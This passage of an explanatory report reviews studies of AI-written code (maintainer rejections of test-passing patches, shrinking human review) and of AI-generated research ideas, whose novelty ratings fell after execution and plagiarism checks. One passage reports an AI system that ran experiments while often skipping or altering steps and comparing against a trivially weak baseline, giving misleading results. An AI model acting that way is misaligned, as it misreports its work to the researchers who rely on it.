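Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 points lower than the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark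 covers a narrow range of task lengths.

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also reported more core functionality failures among its passing patches. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

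### What a maintainer's refusal means

In some of these refusals, experts caught faults that the tests missed. Others were about style or how well a patch fit the project, and a correct patch can fail on either. The maintainers also refused nearly a third of the human patches, although these were small changes, averaging 17 lines, that the same projects had once accepted. METR did not establish how many of these refusals of human patches were false alarms. The maintainers may have found real flaws that earlier reviewers had overlooked, applied newer standards, or simply disagreed.

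Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and the human patches averaged about 90%. METR therefore recalculated the results more leniently, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it above 80%. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The AI models still scored roughly half of what they had scored on the tests alone, so strictness about details does not explain the shortfall.

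The study measures how often maintainers reject code that passes tests, but provides much less evidence on how often they accept code that is wrong. In a side check, maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and they approved a patch for only one problem. METR uses this figure to estimate how often the tests reject valid work, but it also suggests that maintainers seldom accept patches that fail ordinary tests. That is encouraging, although METR did not choose these patches at random, and reviewers who refuse a third of the good human patches will reject many bad ones simply because they are strict. A harder check of reviewers would use patches that pass the ordinary tests but fail stricter ones, like the Django patches that Shen and colleagues gave to AI reviewers.

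The conditions were also somewhat artificial. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, but they could have recognised the human ones, which were already part of their projects. They could not run the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The models, however, had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally could. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept.

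### More code for the same reviewers

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. In a company, reviewers have to fit reviews around their own programming, and AI tools can increase the amount of code they receive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged.

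The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. Some of the increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI use increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. They found no sign that developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

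The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved by a person without comment stayed at about half. Among the pull requests that people did review, the proportion with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

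None of this had an obvious effect on the company's measures of quality. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. After merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature there.

One reading is that review remained effective. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or people may have skipped the changes that least needed their attention. Some results fit this reading. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

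Alternatively, reverts may not reflect the faults that reviewers missed. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of writing a fix. A slightly wrong calculation may never lead to a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features and 1.8 for pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

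Human review may also have been catching few functional faults already, in which case losing some of it would hardly change the number of reverts. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes that resulted from code review affected what the code did. Most of the others improved its structure or documentation.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to trace each later failure back to the change that caused it, and follow the code long enough for slow-developing faults to appear. They could then compare changes that a person commented on, changes that a person approved without comment, and changes that only an AI reviewed. But people choose which changes to review closely, and may choose the riskiest, so a fair comparison would assign changes to the three kinds of review at random. A quicker method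 would be to take random samples of merged pull requests from before and after the rise in AI use, and have experts examine them thoroughly with additional tests. If the later sample had more faults per change, the flat revert rate would be misleading.

### Conflicting trends in public code

Studies of public repositories differ on whether people are reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI research and development code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with such traces, by a median of 8.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were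 closed without an explicit review.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend to the one at He's company. Among merged pull requests written by AI agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human work. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for human work. AI-written code gets more independent review than human code only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less. These studies record whether a review took place, which is weak evidence of how many faults it found.

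### Experiments on finding the bugs

Controlled experiments of programmers searching AI-written code for bugs without help are scarce, and none of the studies described here reports hit rates by both experience and time spent. Khojah and colleagues came close by asking 32 software practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers had planted faults in the files and labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

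Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried the AI label, up to 60% longer for complex code. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. The researchers told participants beforehand that their performance would not be assessed, and did not count how many of the planted faults anyone found. The experiment therefore does not show whether people find more bugs when they look longer at labelled code.

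A much larger classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues, 2026), did record outcomes. It observed 917 students in an introductory programming course who used an AI assistant to write code. Whenever the assistant produced a correct program, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a planted bug. The students knew that something was wrong, because they had been warned that the assistant would probably make mistakes and could see which test had failed. The study therefore measures how well students repair faulty code, which is easier than noticing a fault that no test has revealed. Students succeeded on their next attempt more often with planted bugs than with the assistant's natural errors. Although many of the natural errors came from unclear instructions, the result is another reason to doubt that performance on planted flaws carries over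 to natural ones.

Wen's experiment remains the most direct of these measurements. Its ten students all had similar training and the same time limit. Surveys give some indication of what people do outside the laboratory. About 45% of the professional developers surveyed for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) said they always check AI-generated code before using it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who write code for scientific work, and more than half reported evaluating the code by running it. Their methods of checking varied little with experience, but those with less than about four years' programming experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more.

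The bugs that people find hardest to diagnose often don't crash the program, so running it may not reveal them. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers named misunderstood instructions, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases as the hardest to diagnose. For example, if an AI system wrongly assumes that a blank entry in a data file means zero, the analysis can run without an error and print a plausible average.

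## Expert ratings of AI-generated research ideas, 2024

People can check a program by running it, but testing a research idea can take weeks or months, so reviewers of a proposal have to predict whether the idea would work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers reviewed proposals blind and rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

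All the ideas concerned prompting, a branch of natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language). Researchers in this area look for better ways to instruct a language model, for example by having it check its own answer before replying. Si and colleagues chose prompting because its projects need little computing hardware, so other researchers could later carry out the ideas.

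### Three sets of proposals

The study compared three sets of 49 proposals. Human experts wrote the first set. An AI system wrote the second and ranked its own ideas to select the best. For the third, Si selected the best of the AI system's ideas by hand, in case the automatic ranking had missed good ones. The two AI sets shared 17 ideas (18 according to the paper's appendix), so reviewers saw about 80 different AI ideas.

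The human writers chose from seven topics: social bias, computer code, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. The researchers matched each human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic, so both sides had, for example, 11 proposals on factual accuracy and four on mathematics. Otherwise, one side might have scored higher just because reviewers preferred its topics.

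The experts and the AI system worked from the same instructions, sample proposal and template. The template had sections for the title, the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan in case the method failed.

A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one academic style. Its instructions allowed changes to wording and layout but forbade adding or removing details, and Si checked that every human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The proposals still differed in length, with the human ones averaging 902 words and the AI system's own selection 1,186. If reviewers took length as a sign of careful planning, this difference would have favoured the AI ideas.

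### How the AI system produced its ideas

The AI system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it searched a database of scientific papers, collected up to 120 of them and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas. Its instructions included six sample ideas based on existing papers and the titles of its earlier ideas, which it was asked not to repeat. Half of the time, the instructions also included ten of the papers it had found.

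The system still produced many duplicate ideas. To find them, the researchers used a program that converts each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. They discarded any idea that scored above 0.8 for similarity to an earlier one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, remained. New ideas became rarer the longer the system ran.

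Some of the remaining ideas were still very similar. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have a model consider several possible answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from them, but their similarity of 0.77 was low enough for them to count as different ideas. In *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an October 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Si suggested that the ideas may repeat because a narrow topic allows only a limited number of them, or because the model is unable to produce more. Si considered the question open because the team had made only a simple attempt to increase variety.

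The AI system expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament. In each round, it paired proposals with similar scores and gave a point to the one it judged better. Si and colleagues had tested this kind of comparison on submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected submission, both rewritten as proposals, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

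### The writers and the reviewers

The researchers recruited experts through online groups, social media and a conference. Participants in the United States had to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. The 49 writers came from 26 institutions, and 36 of them were PhD students. The writers had ten days to submit a proposal and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it. Each received $300, and the five with the highest-scoring ideas received another $1,000. The researchers dropped a fiftieth proposal because it essentially paraphrased a published paper's abstract.

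The study had 79 reviewers, 72 of whom had previously reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Twenty-four of the 79 had also written proposals for the study, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Reviewers received $25 per review and spent an average of 32 minutes on each. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea. The researchers assigned the ideas at random within topics the reviewers had chosen, and gave every reviewer at least one human idea and one AI idea.

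Reviewers rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.7 out of 5 on average, but the median was 3. The form defined a 3 as having read several papers on the topic but published none, so in at least half of the reviews the reviewer had never published on it. This matters most for the novelty score, because a reviewer who does not know an earlier paper cannot recognise a copy of it. The form encouraged reviewers to search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new.

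### The scores

Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on five questions. Feasibility meant whether a typical PhD student could carry out the project in one or two months, and expected effectiveness meant whether the method would work better than existing ones. The table gives the average score across all reviews in each set.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas, selected by the AI system | AI ideas, selected by Si |
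|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work, but not by enough for a new paper. A score of 6 meant that the difference was probably enough. The average human idea scored just under 5 for novelty, and the average AI idea scored close to 6. On the separate overall rating, all three sets of ideas averaged below 6, the lowest score for an idea that deserved acceptance at a major conference.

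### Three ways to analyse the same scores

Si and colleagues tested whether these differences could be due to chance in three ways, each of which guards against a different error.

The simplest test treats every review as a separate observation and compares, for example, the 119 reviews of human ideas with the 109 reviews of ideas the AI system selected. But reviews of the same idea are not independent. If one unusually good idea receives four reviews, it counts four times, so a few ideas that happen to be good can make the groups appear to differ in general.

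Averaging the reviews of each idea solves this problem, because each idea then counts once and the comparison is between two groups of 49 ideas. But averaging doesn't correct for some reviewers being harsher than others, so an idea can get a low average because it happened to go to two harsh reviewers.

For the remaining test, the researchers calculated the difference between each reviewer's average scores for AI and human ideas. A harsh reviewer gives low scores to both, so the harshness cancels out. This test also has a weakness, since several reviewers may have seen the same exceptional idea.

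The next table shows how many points higher the AI ideas scored than the human ideas. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Difference from human ideas | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI system's selection | 0.80 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.76 (*p* = 0.03) | 0.94 (*p* < 0.01) |
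| Novelty, Si's selection | 0.97 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.92 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.86 (*p* < 0.01) |
| Excitement, AI system's selection | 0.64 (*p* = 0.04) | 0.62 (*p* = 0.08) | 0.73 (*p* = 0.01) |
| Excitement, Si's selection | 0.91 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.89 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.87 (*p* < 0.01) |
| Overall, AI system's selection | 0.17 (*p* = 1.00) | 0.14 (*p* = 1.00) | 0.24 (*p* = 0.36) |
| Overall, Si's selection | 0.66 (*p* = 0.04) | 0.63 (*p* = 0.06) | 0.66 (*p* = 0.01) |

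Reviewers rated both sets of AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ideas in all three tests, and also in a statistical model that accounted for differences between ideas and between reviewers. Only Si's selection was rated significantly more exciting in all three tests, and only Si's selection had a significantly higher overall score, in two of the tests. No test showed a significant difference in feasibility or expected effectiveness, although the paper's abstract describes the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility.

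Si told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had agreed to claim a difference only if it appeared in every test. That is a sensible precaution, but the results for the two sets of AI ideas are not independent evidence, because some ideas are in both sets and their reviews count twice. This is why the three sets add up to 337 reviews when there were only 298.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Si and colleagues measured reviewer agreement by randomly dividing each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to identify the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. For comparison, they cite 66.0% for the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and calculate 71.9% for ICLR submissions about language models.

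Si and colleagues think agreement was low mainly because the reviewers had no experimental results to look at. The small number of reviews probably contributed too. Each idea had only two to four, so each half consisted of one or two people, whose average would be unreliable even if they were good judges.

In the statistical model, too, a proposal's overall score depended heavily on who reviewed it. The estimated variance due to reviewer generosity (1.07) was about four times the variance due to differences between the ideas (0.26). By contrast, Cortes and Lawrence found about five times as much variance from quality as from generosity in the complete papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. The difference is large, although the two models differ in their details and the estimates for the ideas are imprecise.

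There can be a real difference between groups of ideas even when reviewers disagree this much about single ideas. Each average in the first table comes from more than 100 reviews, so most individual quirks cancel out and the standard error is below 0.2 points. Averaging does not remove a preference that most reviewers share. If experts generally give unusual-sounding proposals too much credit for novelty, adding reviewers would make the result more precise but would not correct that bias.

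Low agreement among reviewers is a bigger problem for anyone choosing individual projects. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that nine of the ten ideas with the highest overall scores came from the AI system. The reviewers saw about 80 AI ideas and 49 human ones, so around six of the top ten would be AI ideas even if the source made no difference. With such low agreement, different reviewers would probably also have produced a rather different top ten.

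Later researchers have reduced the effect of reviewers' generosity by asking them to rank ideas side by side. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation*, Dong, Li and Lin (2026) asked 12 experts to compare proposals that seven AI systems, including a reproduction of Si and colleagues' system, had written from the same starting material. Three experts scored and ranked the proposals in each of 24 groups without knowing which system had written which. The ranks do not depend on generosity, because even a harsh reviewer has to put one proposal first. But the comparison included no human ideas, so it cannot show how AI ideas compare with those of experts.

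### What the overall score rewarded

The overall score followed excitement most closely, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the two scores moved together perfectly. The correlation was 0.73 for novelty, 0.64 for expected effectiveness and only 0.10 for feasibility. Reviewers did see differences in feasibility, since those scores varied about as much as the others, but the differences were only weakly related to the overall score.

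Si and colleagues suggest that reviewers paid more attention to novelty and excitement than to feasibility, but the correlations can't establish causation. A reviewer may have formed a general impression of a proposal first and then chosen an excitement score to match it. Either way, a team that selected projects by their overall scores would give little weight to whether they were feasible.

In their written comments, reviewers noted practical problems. They often found the AI proposals too vague to judge. One reviewer asked how to compute the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation", because the proposal didn't explain it. Others pointed out proposals that used a dataset whose contents didn't suit the purpose, left out an obvious comparison, or assumed that a model can reliably flag its own false statements. One proposal required further training of a 176-billion-parameter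 model, which would need a lot of hardware.

Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing research, but often saw them as small changes to known methods. One reviewer described a human idea as an existing technique with one extra step, in which the model decides whether to use code. Another expected an idea to work but did not consider it groundbreaking. These comments fit the scores, since reviewers gave the AI ideas credit for being different but still saw weaknesses in their plans.

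### Typical human ideas and selected AI ideas

A common objection to the study is that the experts did not submit their best ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot, and the other 12 said they already had one. The writers also compared their submitted idea with past ideas they had worked on and, on average, placed it in the top 43%, slightly better than their median idea.

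This baseline is somewhat stronger than it may seem, because the writers were comparing their proposals with ideas they had already chosen to work on, and people usually choose only ideas they consider promising. But these are the writers' own estimates, and a researcher with an excellent idea had good reason to save it for a paper instead of submitting it for $300.

The AI system's entries, by contrast, were the best of about 200 distinct ideas on each topic. Between four and eleven per topic went to the reviewers, or roughly the top 2% to 6%. The study therefore compared typical ideas from experts with selected ideas from an AI system. Si accepted this objection in the interview and described the human baseline as an average PhD student. In the paper, the researchers planned a harder comparison with papers accepted at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing. They generated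 AI ideas on 23 of the conference's topics and stored them in July 2024, before the conference announced the accepted papers.

The benefit of selection depends on who selected the ideas. Si and colleagues tested Claude's pairwise comparison method on the study's proposals and found that it matched the experts' scores only 53.3% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, so no method could have scored very high on this test. Still, the AI system's own selection may not have been much better than a random sample of its distinct ideas. If so, the objection is weaker for that set.

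The AI ideas Si selected scored an average of 0.49 points higher overall than those the AI system selected. Only Si's set scored significantly higher overall than the human ideas, so the evidence that AI ideas were better overall, and not just more novel, depends on a person having chosen them. Before the study, Si expected the AI ideas to do better, while Yang and Hashimoto expected no difference. The reviewers did not know who had selected an idea, so Si's expectation could not directly influence their scores.

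Letting an AI system generate thousands of ideas and keeping only a few is reasonable for practical purposes, because people would use it that way. But Si estimated that the team spent slightly more on running the models, including early experiments, than the roughly $30,000 it paid to the human participants.

### Sounding new, being new and working

Another objection is that AI proposals may merely sound new. Models trained on human approval may have learned to use words that readers associate with originality. The rewriting step was supposed to remove such differences, but the model was instructed not to rename any methods. The AI system had produced names such as "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition", and any such names would have stayed in the proposals that reviewers read. Experts failed to identify the AI proposals in a test, but this does not rule out the objection, because a name can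 make an idea seem original without revealing who wrote it. Si acknowledged in the interview that the team had not completely ruled out this explanation and planned to analyse word choice.

The novelty score is a reviewer's opinion, formed in about half an hour, on whether an idea differs from everything published before July 2024. Blind review made the comparison fair, but the study had no ground truth for novelty. *LLMs are Creative Reasoners* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, nonetheless presents the study as an objective test of creativity. The AI system compared each of its proposals with the ten most relevant papers it could find and discarded any it judged equivalent to one of them. This check and a similar one for feasibility removed only about 1% of the proposals, and nobody measured how many copies they missed.

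The results may also be specific to prompting. A prompting idea can be a new sequence of instructions, which is easy to invent and describe, whereas an idea in chemistry or biology may depend on knowledge of what is physically possible. Si and colleagues accept that the conclusions could differ in other fields, but defend their choice by arguing that prompting projects are cheap and quick enough to carry out.

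Another reason the researchers had the ideas carried out was to answer the objection that expert ratings are subjective. They first tried to automate the work with an AI system that wrote and ran the code for each idea. The programs ran, but the results could be misleading because the system often skipped or changed steps. In one case, it compared a new method for classifying text with a simple keyword search, which almost any modern method would beat. The researchers therefore recruited people to carry out the projects. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that the scores of the AI ideas then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

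## What happened when the ideas were carried out and traced to sources, 2025

Si and colleagues measured the fall in the AI ideas' scores in an execution study, in which people carry out research ideas as projects and other people then rate the results. They had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the 2024 study. Nineteen worked on a human expert's idea and 24 on one from the AI system, without knowing which kind they had.

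### From proposal to paper

The researchers named the topics they wanted to work on, and Si's team gave each of them a random idea from those topics, since they might have taken only the promising ideas if they had chosen for themselves. They had three months to run the experiments, hand in the code and write a four-page paper, and worked about 103 hours on average. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, and could publish the project as their own.

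These executors could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They could swap a dataset, add a comparison with another method or write out a prompt that the proposal had only described. They had to list every proposed change, and Si's team checked that none altered the method. On average, they made 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas. Some changes were unavoidable. For example, one AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist. The team dropped one project because a participant found the idea so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing the method.

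Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind. Each project received four or five reviews, each taking 52.5 minutes on average. The review form closely followed the 2024 form, so most scores from before and after execution are comparable, although different people gave them. The meaning of the effectiveness score changed somewhat, because the 2024 reviewers predicted whether a method would beat existing ones and the new reviewers judged whether it had.

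### Scores before and after

The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10, with each idea counted once. The last column shows how much more the scores fell for AI ideas than for human ideas.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 (*p* = 0.025) |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 (*p* = 0.001) |
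| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 (*p* = 0.004) |

Reviewers of the proposals gave the AI ideas an average of 6.003 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.833. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored 4.125, a drop of 1.878 points, and the human ideas scored 4.782, a drop of 0.051. On the form for finished projects, a 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, a 5 meant mixed results and a 3 meant that the method was mostly no better. Reviewers had therefore expected the average AI idea to bring some improvement, but its final score fell between "mixed results" and "mostly no better".

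The ranking reversed on all four measures, but the evidence for the reversal is much weaker than the evidence for the fall. When each idea is counted once, none of the human ideas' leads is statistically significant (*p* between 0.18 and 0.59). When every review is counted separately, the human ideas lead significantly on excitement, effectiveness, overall score and soundness (a new question about the quality of the experiments). That analysis treats several reviews of one project as independent, a weakness it also had in the 2024 study. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution, and they write that they cannot confirm it. The study supports the narrower conclusion that reviewers of the proposals had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. Both groups' average overall scores were below 4, a score that meant rejection at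 a major conference.

The human ideas' average effectiveness score barely changed when the ideas were carried out, but experts predicted the effectiveness of individual ideas poorly. The correlation between predicted and observed effectiveness was 0.02 across the 19 human ideas and 0.17 across the 24 AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was negative (−0.32), so the proposals that had excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting papers.

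With so few ideas, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and none of these did. Each proposal also had only two to four reviewers, who agreed little with each other, and noisy scores can hide a real relationship. Experts may therefore still be able to predict which ideas will work, but a team that had used these scores to choose among the AI ideas, or among the human ones, would have gained little or nothing.

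### What the reviewers had missed on paper

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to see what had changed. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might be useless. After the ideas were carried out, almost all reviewers discussed the results. One gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy.

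Reviewers also noticed weaknesses that did not depend on the results. They complained that one AI project used different measurements from earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computing. Such comments were rare in the 2024 reviews, although reviewers could in principle have caught some of these problems from the step-by-step experiment plans in the proposals. Other complaints were partly about the executor. For example, when a reviewer asked for more discussion of why a method produced its results, the fault may have been in the write-up.

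The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment does not change whether an idea is new. Reviewers were now asked to compare each idea with work published up to December 2024, several months later than before, but this applied to human ideas too. A finished paper may make it easier to see what a method with an impressive name does. Alternatively, reviewers disappointed by the results may have marked everything down. Changes in ideas' novelty scores correlated with changes in their overall scores (0.81), which fits this last explanation but does not establish it.

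### Other reasons for the fall

The loss of human judges does not explain why the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell more than those of the human ideas. Six AI proposals included plans for people to judge the output, and the executors replaced these judges with a language model or another automatic measure to save time and money. None of the human proposals lost a human evaluation this way. One of the six, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had impressed a 2024 reviewer because native speakers of several languages would rate the results. After execution, a reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six ideas, the extra fall in effectiveness went from 1.83 to 1.87 points.

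Executors also spent more time on the human ideas (112.6 hours on average, compared with 93.7 for the AI ideas), which may have improved those projects. Some of that difference may have come from the ideas themselves, if some AI proposals took less work to test. But executors of the AI ideas rated themselves as more familiar with their topics (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9), which should have helped the AI side. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original plan. Because only one person carried out each idea, the results can't separate the quality of a single idea from the skill of its executor. With 19 projects in one group and 24 in the other, a few unusually good or bad executors could shift a group's average.

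Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. An unusually high score is often partly luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to average. This is a serious problem when researchers follow up only the top scorers. Here they assigned the ideas at random, but a random sample can still have unusually high or low scores by chance. The 24 AI ideas had an average predicted effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.47 and 5.55 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for the full set.

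If all of that was luck, regression to the mean would have lowered the AI ideas' scores by about half a point and raised the human ideas' scores by 0.3, which accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.83 points. The remaining difference of about one point might not be statistically significant with only 43 projects. But the executed ideas' original novelty scores were close to the averages of the full sets, so regression to the mean explains almost none of the fall in novelty scores.

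A harsher group of reviewers would also have lowered the scores of human ideas, but of those scores, only the overall one fell noticeably. The effect of the dropouts is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, all but one for personal reasons, according to Si and colleagues. The study also covered only ideas about prompting, and its AI ideas came from one system built on a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may differ for newer systems and other kinds of research.

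### Looking for the source of an idea

The novelty scores were opinions both before and after execution. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested novelty more directly by asking experts to search for earlier work that an AI-written research document resembled. They told the experts to presume that the document was plagiarised, an instruction the 2024 reviewers did not have.

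Thirteen experts examined 50 documents, 40 from the AI system that Si and colleagues built and ten from The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi produced 36 of the documents by running Si's system on 12 topics. Twelve experts each received five proposals from these runs and chose the three closest to their own field. The other 14 documents were examples that the makers of the two systems had published. The experts often spent more than an hour on a document, about twice as long as the average review took in the 2024 study.

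They rated each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant its method matched that of existing work point by point. A 4 meant it borrowed a significant part of its method from earlier papers, which Gupta and Pruthi compare to "mosaic plagiarism", or patching together other people's work. A 1 meant the document was completely novel, and only two received that score.

The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the people who wrote the earlier papers whether the resemblance was as close as the expert claimed, and adjusted the scores to match their answers. After this, 12 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. None of the documents credited the work they resembled.

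Asking the original authors was a useful check because they know their methods best. They were more cautious than the experts, lowering the score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. This reduces the worry that they exaggerated their own influence, but it also shows how unreliable a single expert's rating was. Most documents had only one expert, who may have overstated some resemblances and missed others. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard 24% as a lower bound.

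A close match with an earlier paper shows that an idea is not new, but it does not show that the model plagiarized that paper. Two researchers can arrive at the same method independently, and a language model may do something similar by combining familiar techniques. The cause of the match makes little difference to a team deciding whether a project is worth doing.

### What the instruction changed

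Gupta and Pruthi's own peer reviewers questioned the instruction to presume plagiarism, because people who expect to find copying may see it in ordinary similarities. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the same is true of programmers looking for bugs. A programmer who assumes that the code has bugs will find more of them, and can then confirm each one. In their view, experts who are not looking for copying miss it, as had happened with AI-written documents in earlier studies. One of them, Gupta, had started by examining ten published examples from the two systems, and found substantial overlap with earlier work in six. (These six are part of the 50, with their scores adjusted after the original authors had replied.)

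The comparison with bugs is only partly right, because a test can settle whether a bug is real, whereas the original authors had to judge how much similarity was too much. But it explains why the two studies reached such different results. People usually notice a missing citation or a wrong number only if they are looking for it, and the 2024 reviewers, like many readers of the stem cell trial, were not mainly looking for this kind of fault.

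It is unclear how much of the difference was due to the instruction alone, because the experts in 2025 also had more time, worked on documents close to their own field and mostly read different proposals. A proper test would give the same documents and equal time to two groups of similar experts, and tell only one group to search for a source.

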